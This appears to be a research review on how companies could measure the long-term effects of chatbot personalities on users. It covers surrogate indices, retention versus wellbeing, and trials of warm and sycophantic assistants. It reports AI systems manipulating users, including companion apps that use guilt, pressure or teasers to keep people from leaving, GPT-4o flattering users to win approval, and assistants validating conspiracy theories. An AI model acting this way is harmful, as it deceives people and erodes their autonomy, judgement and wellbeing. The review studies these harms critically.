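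Learning from experiments has a statistical trap too. In any single test, the new version's group may by chance contain slightly more people with steady lives. That group will then look better on both the early measurement and the outcome, even if the new version does nothing. Over many tests with small effects, these coincidences recreate the misleading pattern found among individual users. Let b be the slope among individual users and g the slope between true effects. If V is the variance of the true effects on the early measurement and N the variance of the chance errors, a simple regression across experiments gives

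$$\text{estimated slope} = \frac{gV + bN}{V + N}$$

With g = −1.3, b = 2 and equal variances, the estimate is +0.35, which has the wrong sign. Adding more tests of the same size doesn't help, because each one has its own chance errors.

Bibaut and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing the users in each past test randomly into two halves. They take the early effect from one half and the long-term effect from the other, so that chance errors in the two are unrelated. If k stands for a past test and the numbers 1 and 2 for its halves, a simple form of the estimate is

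$$\hat{g} = \frac{\sum_k \hat{\tau}^{S}_{k,1}\,\hat{\tau}^{Y}_{k,2}}{\sum_k \hat{\tau}^{S}_{k,1}\,\hat{\tau}^{S}_{k,2}}$$

Their method can also allow for a direct effect if some early measurement reflects it closely enough. For a chatbot, that measurement might be how often the assistant endorses users' false claims. The company would still need past experiments that recorded both these endorsements and the users' later wellbeing. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) extends the method to curved relationships, which would matter if using an assistant helped people up to a point and then began to harm them.

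Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, tried a related method on 196 past experiments at the delivery company DoorDash to predict the effect on day 55 from the first 20 days. For each new experiment, their method finds the past experiments whose early effects followed the most similar course, then uses only those to predict the later effect.

Hartog and colleagues had good reason not to rely on an ordinary surrogate index for the DoorDash data. If surrogacy and comparability held in a simple linear form, treatment effects would develop over time in the same way as the control group's average, but they clearly didn't (p = 0.00002). The new method made smaller errors than versions of the surrogate index that used only group averages. Hartog and colleagues couldn't compare it with the ordinary index because they didn't have the necessary individual data.

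Few companies have enough long experiments to do this. A company needs at least as many as its index has measurements, and usually far more. The ones it has may also be unrepresentative, since teams tend to stop tests early when the effects are very large.

### New methods for doubtful surrogates

Several methods published in 2026 try to use early measurements without assuming they are fully reliable. Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, correct for hidden causes, such as free time, by using proxies, which are measurements related to the hidden cause. For example, the hours at which someone opens an app might be a proxy for free time. How well the correction works depends on the quality of the proxies.

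*A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) examines how the estimated long-term effect changes if surrogacy is false. The method starts from an assumption about how strongly the version and the outcome remain related among people with the same early measurements. It gives a corrected estimate if that relationship is known, and otherwise a range of long-term effects that the data allow. A company could use this range to see whether its favourable prediction depends on surrogacy being exactly true.

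Liu and colleagues combine an estimate that assumes surrogacy with one that doesn't. If w is the weight on the surrogacy assumption, the combined estimate is

$$\hat{\tau}(w) = (1-w)\,\hat{\tau}_{\text{without}} + w\,\hat{\tau}_{\text{with}}$$

The procedure sets w by weighing the gain in precision against the apparent bias. In the HIV trial, the two estimates differed so much that it set w to only 0.08, giving a combined estimate of about 60 cells. In simulations with 1,000 participants, the method's confidence intervals were sometimes too narrow when the surrogacy assumption was moderately wrong, because the bias was then hard to distinguish from chance. This problem disappeared with 20,000 participants.

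To handle the continuing effect of a permanent change, Sigerson and colleagues mention methods that assume that what happens to users next depends only on their current state and the version they have. Suppose 1% of unaffected users become dependent on an assistant each month, and 20% of dependent users recover. If p is the share who are dependent after t months, then

$$p_{t+1} = 0.01 + 0.79\,p_t$$

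The share of dependent users starts at zero, reaches 1% after one month and 3.6% after six, and eventually settles at about 4.8%. A company could predict this from early data if it measured dependence itself and the monthly rates stayed the same. The forecast would be too low if each month of praise made users more likely to become dependent in the next.

All of these methods still need long-term data. Liu and colleagues' procedure requires the final outcome for at least some of the people in the trial, and in the HIV study they had it for 63%. Workshop participants agreed that a company can't validate a surrogate without running some long experiments, though they thought even a few would be very valuable.

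Athey and colleagues hope that researchers will build a shared library of early measurements that have correctly predicted long-term effects in several studies. The tests that Chai, Meta and Slingshot AI described could contribute evidence about engagement, but not about mental health or dependence.

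## Would optimising for long-term retention protect users?

A company that optimised for long-term retention could still launch a version that harms people while they keep coming back. Even if it could predict six-month retention perfectly from one week of data, it would only avoid versions that increase visits now but lose subscribers within six months.

A company that uses retention to stand in for users' welfare can go wrong in two ways. It can predict retention badly, or it can predict retention well when retention and welfare move in opposite directions. Let τ_R be the true effect of a new personality on six-month retention, in percentage points, and let the same symbol with a hat be the company's forecast. Let τ_Y be the true effect on a wellbeing scale, and suppose the company treats each point of retention as worth k points of wellbeing. Its total error is

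$$k\hat{\tau}_R - \tau_Y = k(\hat{\tau}_R - \tau_R) + (k\tau_R - \tau_Y)$$

As an invented example, suppose the company forecasts a gain of 3 points in retention, the true gain is 2, k is 0.5, and wellbeing falls by 0.4. The company believes its users are 1.5 points better off, an error of 1.9 points. A perfect forecast would only reduce the error to 1.4 points, and collecting more data would not reduce it further.

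### Why return visits might show benefit

People do leave products that waste their time. Bing's users eventually searched less when it gave them worse results, and Facebook's users became less active over two years without its clickbait filters. Cunningham and colleagues define retention as a measure of people's active choice to use a platform, whereas clicks and viewing time measure what they do once there.

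OpenAI uses similar reasoning when it treats return visits, but not time spent, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Someone who gets lab results explained in two minutes and returns a month later with another question would count as a success. In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI also argued that its goals match its users' goals because people whom ChatGPT helps will keep paying for it.

The company repeated part of this position when it decided to test advertisements on its free and cheapest paid tiers. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) includes the promise "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." The promise does not rule out optimising for return visits. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, offered a "cynic's take" that OpenAI would optimise for retention, then conversion, then revenue per user. OpenAI planned to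 put the advertisements below ChatGPT's answers, so more visits would give it more places to show them.

### Crisps, salad and one more message

A party guest who empties a bowl of crisps may want more, or may hope the host takes the bowl away. The host can't tell which just from how much the guest ate. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model this problem mathematically for online platforms. They divide each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treat the reflective self's preferences as what the person really wants.

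In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a person's reflective self decides whether to open the app. The person then keeps going automatically as long as each item appeals to their impulsive self, and can choose to leave only when an item doesn't. Kleinberg and colleagues had feeds of posts and videos in mind, but the model also works for a chatbot if we treat each exchange of messages as an item.

Let v be the average value of an exchange while the person still wants to talk, and W the value of spending that time on something else. After each exchange, q is the probability that the person still wants more, and p is the probability that the impulsive self carries on regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". The expected length of a conversation, T, and its net value to the user, S, are

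$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In each formula, the first term covers the exchanges the person wanted and the second covers the unwanted ones that followed, which bring no benefit and use up time worth W. If S would be negative, the person doesn't open the app.

The table uses invented values of v = 1.4 and W = 1.

| Version of the chatbot | Wanted exchanges | Unwanted exchanges | Total | Net value to the user |
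|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.80, p = 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Useful for longer (q = 0.83, p = 0) | 6 | 0 | 6 | 2.4 |
| More moreish (q = 0.80, p = 0.50) | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Moreish to the limit (q = 0.80, p = 0.67) | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0 |

An A/B test that measured conversation length would give the same result for the useful version, which makes users better off, and the more moreish one, which makes them worse off. The version with the longest conversations does users no good, and if the company made it any more moreish, people would abruptly quit.

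Return visits are more informative. Suppose W varies evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 across the population, because some people have better things to do than others. Then 90% of people would open the original version, and the same share would open the one that stays useful for longer, but only 67% would open the more moreish one. This is why Kleinberg and colleagues recommend looking at how many people choose to visit as well as how long they stay.

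This is a good argument for preferring retention to time spent, but it holds only if people foresee how a visit will go and decide deliberately whether to start one. A notification or a habit can bring someone back without much thought, and Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit out of their model. People's considered judgement can also be mistaken. A writer who wrongly believes an assistant's praise is an accurate review of their novel will value hearing more of it.

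### Paying people to use their phones less

Experiments show how much habit and weak self-control can affect social media use. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

To measure habit, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Using the apps less also made it easier to keep using them less. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used them 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less.

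To measure self-control, the researchers gave another randomly selected group a tool for setting daily time limits that took effect the next day. Nobody paid participants to use it, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits through the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. People who always stopped when they meant to would have little reason to pay for a tool that blocks their own apps.

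Allcott and colleagues then used an economic model to combine the two effects. They estimated that people would use the apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day if they had no self-control problems. This is more than the 22-minute reduction from the time limits because overuse today strengthens the habit that leads to overuse later.

Self-control problems affected participants very unevenly. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that these problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

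The experiment measured minutes of use, and a person who spends 20 fewer minutes on Instagram may still open it every day. But habit could plausibly raise return visits too. If a new personality leads people to use an assistant more in the first month, some of their visits in the sixth month may come from habit rather than any continuing benefit.

Participants also acted with less foresight than Kleinberg and colleagues' model assumes. They recognised that phone use was habit-forming, and correctly predicted that the payments would reduce their use even after the payments ended. Yet in the three weeks before the payments began, they cut back by only 12% of what the economic model predicts for people who take habit formation into account. People in the control group also underestimated their future use by about 4%.

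People can benefit from a product even if they overuse it. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, while estimates of one platform's total benefit to Americans range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. The payments improved participants' overall wellbeing by only 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration. The improvement from time limits was 0.04 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance.

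The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and none of the results concern chatbots. People also stay on social media partly because their friends are there, a reason that applies less to a private assistant.

### Replies to a goodbye

Engagement data rarely record what a person wanted to do. A goodbye is an exception, because the user has just said they want to stop. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps respond when users say goodbye.

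Researchers had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly with six companion apps and then said goodbye. They recorded 200 replies to the goodbye from each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used guilt, curiosity or pressure to try to keep the user there, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for mental wellness, never did this, so a companion app can evidently do without these tactics.

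De Freitas and colleagues then tested the effect on 1,161 adults. Each person talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. After a neutral farewell, people sent another 0.23 messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. De Freitas and colleagues describe an increase of up to 14-fold, though these averages imply nearly 16-fold. When the chatbot pleaded with people not to leave, saying it existed solely for them, they sent 0.93 messages. When it role-played grabbing their arm, they sent 1.59.

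Curiosity explained much of the effect when the chatbot promised to reveal something. After the other replies, anger explained some of the extra messages, as people stayed to object. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed, and guilt had no detectable effect, even when the chatbot appealed to it. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that in 75% of them the user repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite, including one who offered to talk again after eight that evening.

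A company that measured messages or minutes would count all of this as success. Whether retention would reveal the problem depends on the tactic. In another experiment, 1,137 adults read one of these exchanges on a fictional app and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to leave the app |
|---|---|---|
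| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Promise to say one more thing | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Plea not to leave | 0.93 | 70.0 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 73.8 |

The needy and coercive replies made people much more likely to say they would leave, so a company that watched retention might well remove them. But the promise to say one more thing had the largest effect on engagement and no significant effect on the intention to leave, even though people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. The promise resembles the teasers that OpenAI later reduced in GPT-5.3 Instant.

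These ratings record what people said after reading a single exchange, and none of the experiments followed anyone for months. Users might eventually tire of a chatbot that always has one more thing to say. De Freitas and colleagues found that the tactic worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, but this is little evidence of how well it would work the hundredth time.

### How dependence can raise retention

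Retention gives little protection against a harm that makes people want to return.

Suppose 600 of every 1,000 users would still be using the current version of an assistant after six months. A new, more flattering version makes 30 of the 1,000 dependent on it. All 30 stay, but only 18 of them would have stayed with the current version, so the new version keeps 12 more users. It also loses 7 others who would have stayed but find the flattery annoying. Retention rises from 60% to 60.5%, and the rise comes entirely from people the assistant has harmed.

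The new version might also help some people, and the retention figure would be the same if 12 users had stayed because they were learning Spanish. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that a person who keeps choosing the same kind of conversation may have wanted it all along, or may want it because of earlier conversations. So a company can't treat the repeated choice as independent evidence that the assistant is good for the person.

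### Asking people later

A company could instead ask users weeks or months later whether they are satisfied. Their answers can reveal what engagement doesn't. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that Facebook users engage more with material that comes close to breaking the platform's rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it.

But satisfaction surveys are hard to use for choosing between versions. An internal Facebook document quoted by Cunningham and colleagues describes them as often too noisy to guide everyday product decisions. A major change to Facebook's ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by just 0.5%. Results also depend on how questions are worded, and platforms find it difficult to get answers other than four or five on a five-point scale. People who have left the product may never see the survey.

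Satisfaction can even rise with dependence. Someone who has stopped confiding in friends may be more satisfied with an assistant in month six than in week one, because they now confide only in the assistant.

Completed tasks, which OpenAI says it cares about, are a more concrete target. This target works well for fixing a spreadsheet but badly for keeping someone company, which has no natural end. An assistant can also complete a task that the user would have been better off not delegating.

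In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found examples of this among 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgments or personal decisions to the assistant. Some people asked for complete romantic messages, with instructions on when to send them, and appeared to use them word for word. Some who sent messages drafted by the assistant later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". A measure of completed tasks would count these conversations as successes.

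In a separate set of user-rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The ratings suggest that immediate approval is a poor way to detect the harm, though they don't prove that the harm made people happier with the replies.

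### Asking what people want on reflection

The regrets that Sharma and colleagues found suggest another target: whether users endorse their own use when they think about it. Allcott and colleagues distinguish features that people would choose in advance from those they would rather not have but use anyway. A company could describe two personalities to users and ask which they would want for the next six months, or ask how much time they want to spend with the assistant and compare that with the time they actually spend.

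In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the gap between wanted and actual use measures moreishness. For the chatbot with higher moreishness in the earlier table, this gap is one exchange out of six. The company shouldn't aim only to minimise the gap, because a person who never uses the assistant has no unwanted use but also gets no benefit.

Developers can learn the same thing from behaviour by interrupting conversations with a reminder to take a break. People who still want to talk will carry on, while those who were continuing on impulse are more likely to stop. OpenAI introduced reminders of this kind in August 2025. If more people left at the reminder with a new personality than with the old one, that would suggest the new personality was keeping them longer than they wanted.

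Reflection helps only when people can recognise the problem. Some users in Sharma and colleagues' study adopted conspiracy theories that the assistant had validated, and acted on them. They might well have endorsed those conversations if asked.

### Measuring life outside the product

The most direct approach is to measure wellbeing itself, with questionnaires on mood, anxiety or life satisfaction. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically have small effects on these measures, less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to study one large change and found no difference in general wellbeing between people who had the change and a group that had gone six months without it.

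Harm to a small group is especially hard to detect this way. If a new personality lowered wellbeing by one standard deviation in 1% of users and didn't affect anyone else, the average would fall by 0.01 standard deviations. A company would need about 157,000 completed questionnaires from each group for an 80% chance of detecting that. Narrower outcomes are easier to measure. For example, platforms have reduced unwanted contact from strangers among teenagers without being able to show any change in general wellbeing. A wellbeing score can also miss a false belief that makes someone very happy.

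Contact with other people is a narrower outcome that is directly relevant to dependence. A company could ask users how often they saw friends last week, or whom they last talked to about something important. Less contact isn't always bad. Some people are right to leave an abusive partner, and an assistant may comfort someone who already had nobody to talk to. The answers also depend on users' memory and honesty, and a company can't check them against its own data.

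Because these measures fail in different ways, a company can learn more by comparing them. A user who returns every day and reports being satisfied is probably fine if they see friends as often as before, but may not be if they have stopped seeing them. A company could keep retention as its main metric and use contact with others, regret and wellbeing as guardrails. But it shouldn't also train the assistant to improve the survey answers, because the assistant may learn to get better answers by flattering users, as GPT-4o learned to get thumbs-ups.

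## What have trials lasting weeks found about warm and agreeable assistants?

In several trials since 2025, researchers have randomly assigned each participant to one version of an assistant for three or four weeks. Participants rate their conversations, much as users do in an A/B test, but they also answer questions about loneliness, mood and the people in their lives. Comparing the early ratings with the later answers suggests what a company would have missed if it had chosen a version based on the first day's ratings.

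These trials provide little evidence about whether people would return on their own, because the researchers paid participants to come back. They are more useful for learning how people's feelings about an assistant and about other people change with repeated use.

### Five strengths of warmth

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials. The researchers asked 2,028 people, chosen to match the UK adult population in age, gender and race, to talk to an assistant for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Versions of the assistant differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. The version that sought one most strongly joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and behaved as if it were invested in the user, while the version at the other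 extreme was cold and formal.

The researchers controlled this trait with a steering vector. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, and a steering vector is another list that researchers add to these to push the model's replies towards a chosen trait. They multiply the vector by a number, λ, to set the strength of the push, and a negative λ pushes the replies away from the trait. The trial used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, with about 400 people on each.

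A system prompt would have been simpler than steering, but users can get a prompted assistant to change its style by asking. When simulated users did this, prompted models shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions (λ above zero) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below zero) on a 100-point scale. A company that stopped the test there would have launched a warm version. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The warm versions lost 0.17 points per conversation, which looks like a novelty effect, while the cold ones gained 0.19 as people got used to them. If both trends continued at the same rate, the gap would close after about 12 more conversations, but it could just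 as well level off above zero.

Warmth made the assistant more pleasant but did not clearly change how helpful people rated it. Over the month, the warm versions scored 0.2 points higher on helpfulness (95% interval −1.9 to 2.3), and this difference didn't change with time.

### The most popular dose

More warmth wasn't always better. Kirk and colleagues described the relationship between strength and ratings with a dose-response curve, of the kind pharmacologists use for drugs:

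$$\text{rating}(\lambda) = b_0 + b_1\lambda + b_2\lambda^2 + b_3\lambda^3$$

The estimated b₁ was positive, so ratings rise with λ at first, but b₂ and b₃ were negative, so ratings fall once λ is large. With invented values of 60, 6, −4 and −4 for the four coefficients, the five versions would score 54, 56.5, 60, 61.5 and 58. A company whose assistant was at λ = 0 would see ratings fall if it tested λ = 1, and might conclude that its users didn't want a warmer assistant. If it tested λ = 0.5 instead, it would see ratings rise.

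In the trial, λ = 0.5 was the most engaging of the five strengths. It also made people most attached to the assistant, most inclined to see it as a friend, and most interested in AI companionship afterwards. A company that used A/B tests to find the most appealing level of warmth would therefore have chosen the one that made people most attached.

Commercial assistants were already becoming more relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the scores rose by about one point a year on the ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as the steered model at λ = 0.28, so making it warmer could still make it more popular.

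The curve may also help explain why, in 2025, people mocked the HH version of GPT-4o but kept using the milder GG. The comparison is loose because HH's main fault was flattery. However, the steering vector also affected flattery, and the model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89% as λ rose from −1.5 to 1.5. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of a friendly manner from that of agreeing with the user.

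### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but some gamblers, for example, feel a stronger urge to play even as they enjoy it less.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the assistant. They measured wanting mainly by separation distress, asking participants at the end of each week how strongly they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. People with a relationship-seeking version scored 6 points higher on the 100-point distress scale. Distress rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the assistant, so a two-week trial would probably have missed it.

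Sadness at losing an assistant isn't necessarily a sign of harm, since friends also become less exciting and harder to part with over time. But people in a healthy friendship usually come to feel better understood, and in this trial that feeling declined by 1.7 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones.

In a separate experiment, the researchers gave 1,506 people only one session with the assistant. About a month later, those who had used a warm version were no more interested in AI companionship than those who had used a cold one. In the experiment with four weeks of regular use, however, people with a warm version scored 5.8 points higher on this question than people with a cold one. The researchers randomly assigned people to versions within each experiment, but not to one session or a month of use, so the contrast between the two experiments is weaker evidence.

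The trial's behavioural test gave less support to the idea that warmth creates attachment. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the assistant, and 44% did. Overall, they weren't significantly more likely to say goodbye to the warm versions than to the cold ones, partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest version. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high among people who had used the assistant for a month as among those who had used it once.

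Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by how their own liking and wanting had changed over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They treat liking an assistant less while wanting it more as a possible sign of dependence. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. When people also discussed personal problems instead of politics, one more person showed it for every 11.

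The one-in-23 figure is uncertain. The test was one-sided, meaning it could detect only an increase (p = 0.025), and a two-sided test would have been borderline significant. Each person's trend in wanting was also based on only four weekly answers to one question. Liking ratings started higher for the warm versions and so had further to fall, which means some people may be in this group only because the novelty wore off. Nobody in the group received a diagnosis of dependence.

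### No change in health after four weeks

Participants felt slightly better (by 2.5 points) right after talking to a warm version than after talking to a cold one. This boost weakened over the month and didn't lead to better health. Before and after the trial, people completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into two scores, and both were nearly the same for the warm and cold groups at the end of the month.

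The 95% interval for the difference in emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so a large average effect in either direction is unlikely. But the interval still allows for a fall of a full standard deviation in 5% of people.

The topic of conversation did make a small difference. People who discussed personal problems for a month finished with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed British policy. Comparison with the single-session experiment suggests that the political discussions helped somewhat and the personal ones had no effect, though again people weren't randomly assigned between the two experiments. An assistant that people turn to for comfort might therefore leave them worse off by replacing a more beneficial activity, without harming them directly.

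### Agreement that kept its appeal

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, studied agreement more directly. They used system prompts to make three versions of GPT-4o with the same tone and format. The sycophantic version supported the user's views, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking a side, and the challenging one questioned the user's reasoning. Because GPT-4o tended to validate people even without being told to, the researchers ran the neutral version's replies through the model again to remove any praise or agreement.

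In the main study, 1,364 American adults either used one of these versions or belonged to a group with no assigned assistant. Those assigned an assistant had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. They chose from 16 topics, each involving something possibly unwise that the user had done or was considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Agreement could do harm in these situations, so the results may overstate the effect of sycophancy in everyday use.

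From the start, people with the sycophantic version felt better understood, found the conversations more helpful, were in a better mood afterwards and were more inclined to follow the advice. A one-day test would clearly have favoured it. Three weeks later it still scored higher, and people felt even better understood than at the beginning, although the assistant had no memory of earlier conversations. If the effects outside the conversations matter, a company that ran a longer test with the same ratings would have become more confident in the wrong choice.

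People in the sycophantic group were less satisfied with their real-world interactions than people in the neutral group, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is 0.20 standard deviations. If scores in both groups are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the assistant had no effect.

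People in the sycophantic group didn't spend less time with others, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the assistant instead changed what they compared their friends and families with. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other humans than by the assistant by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction, but the researchers randomised the assistant, not the gap, so something else could have caused both the narrower gap and the difference in satisfaction.

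Another possible explanation is that an assistant that always takes the user's side makes people think worse of whoever they argued with. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with 1,099 people and found that one sycophantic conversation about a conflict didn't make them blame the other person more. But one conversation may not be enough to reveal such an effect.

The sycophantic group also moved closer to treating the assistant as an alternative to friends and family for personal advice. They still leaned towards friends and family, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale than the neutral group did.

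### What one conversation could have revealed

A company might have detected some of these changes on the first day if it had asked users about them. In another study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal situation with the sycophantic or neutral version, then imagine discussing it with someone they would normally confide in. Compared with the neutral group, people who used the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18) and were more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

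This suggests that a short A/B test is weak partly because of its questions, not just its length. Detecting a difference of 0.20 standard deviations with 80% probability takes only about 390 answers from each group. A company testing each version on 100,000 users could easily collect that many even if very few responded, although those who did might not be typical.

Asking people which version they prefer wouldn't have helped. In a separate study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they most wanted to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. The study's method is close to the side-by-side comparison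 that OpenAI used to train GPT-4o. The result also suggests that letting users pick their assistant's personality would leave many with a sycophantic one.

The findings on social life need replication. Ibrahim and colleagues named four main outcomes before the three-week study, and only the one on seeking advice showed a clear difference between the sycophantic and neutral groups. The sycophantic assistant didn't make people less humble about their opinions, lead them to rate themselves further above average, or significantly reduce how well they felt other people understood them. It didn't change their general mood either. Satisfaction with social life was one of a longer list of exploratory measures, and the more outcomes researchers examine, the more likely one is to differ by chance.

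### Why the appeal faded in only one trial

The results of Kirk and colleagues give companies reason to hope that users will tire of an overly agreeable assistant on their own, but the results of Ibrahim and colleagues don't.

The length of the trials doesn't explain the difference. If the gap in Kirk and colleagues' trial shrank steadily, it would have fallen from 11 points to about 7 by the twelfth conversation, when Ibrahim and colleagues' trial ended.

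The comparison groups explain some of the difference between the trials. About half of the narrowing in the earlier trial happened because people came to like the cold versions more. In the later trial, Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral assistant had the same conversational style as the sycophantic one, so people had less to get used to. The questions also differed. In the earlier trial, people's ratings of how engaging and likeable the assistant was faded, but their ratings of its helpfulness held steady, as they roughly did in the later trial.

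But the two trials disagree about whether people feel better understood over time. One plausible reason is that jokes and claims of friendship become repetitive, while support for a decision the user has just made feels new each time. Neither trial varied friendliness and agreement separately, so this is only a guess. If it is right, a longer test would expose a merely charming assistant sooner than one that always takes the user's side.

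### The OpenAI and MIT trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The updated report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found no significant effect of these assignments on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

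The engaging voice is the closest thing in this trial to a personality change, and using it for four weeks had no detectable benefit or harm. This doesn't contradict Ibrahim and colleagues' findings, because the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as theirs. With about 327 people in each voice or text group, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations.

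People who chose to use the chatbot more than the trial required had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. This is only a correlation, since people who are already lonely may talk to a chatbot more.

The 981 people were also a select group, because the researchers excluded 61% of the 2,539 who enrolled, mostly for missing daily tasks or surveys. The analysis would have left out anyone who quit because the chatbot annoyed or upset them. To avoid this problem, companies normally count everyone they assigned to a version.

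Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found a clear change in the same trial when they looked at whom participants would choose to talk to about personal issues. Participants could choose an AI, a human, both or neither. Over the four weeks, the overall share choosing an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

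| Assigned conversations | Would choose an AI, before | After | Would choose a human, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Despite random assignment, the groups started with different preferences. After adjusting for this, Shi and colleagues found that the odds of choosing an AI were three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group.

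People's preferences can start to shift towards AI within minutes. In two other experiments by Shi and colleagues, people spent five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to the stranger. Preferences shifted towards AI even among people who had originally asked for a human. In a first-day test, this would have looked like a success for the assistant. The four-week trial found that a preference for AI can also grow over a month of ordinary use, and that some people become less willing to turn to a human.

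These experiments varied the topic or the partner, not the assistant's personality, so their evidence on personality is indirect. In the four-week trial, people whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose an AI afterwards. But people who confide more in a chatbot also give it more feelings to validate, so the validation may not have caused the preference. All the preferences are also self-reported, so they don't show whether anyone stopped calling a friend.

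### Comparing an assistant with no assistant

To find a harm that both versions in a trial cause, researchers have to compare people who use an assistant with people who don't.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 625 regular ChatGPT users who agreed to give up AI assistants. The researchers randomly assigned them to stop for either two weeks or one day, and blocked 36 services in their browsers. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also spent time with more people in person. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Emotional state and general wellbeing didn't change.

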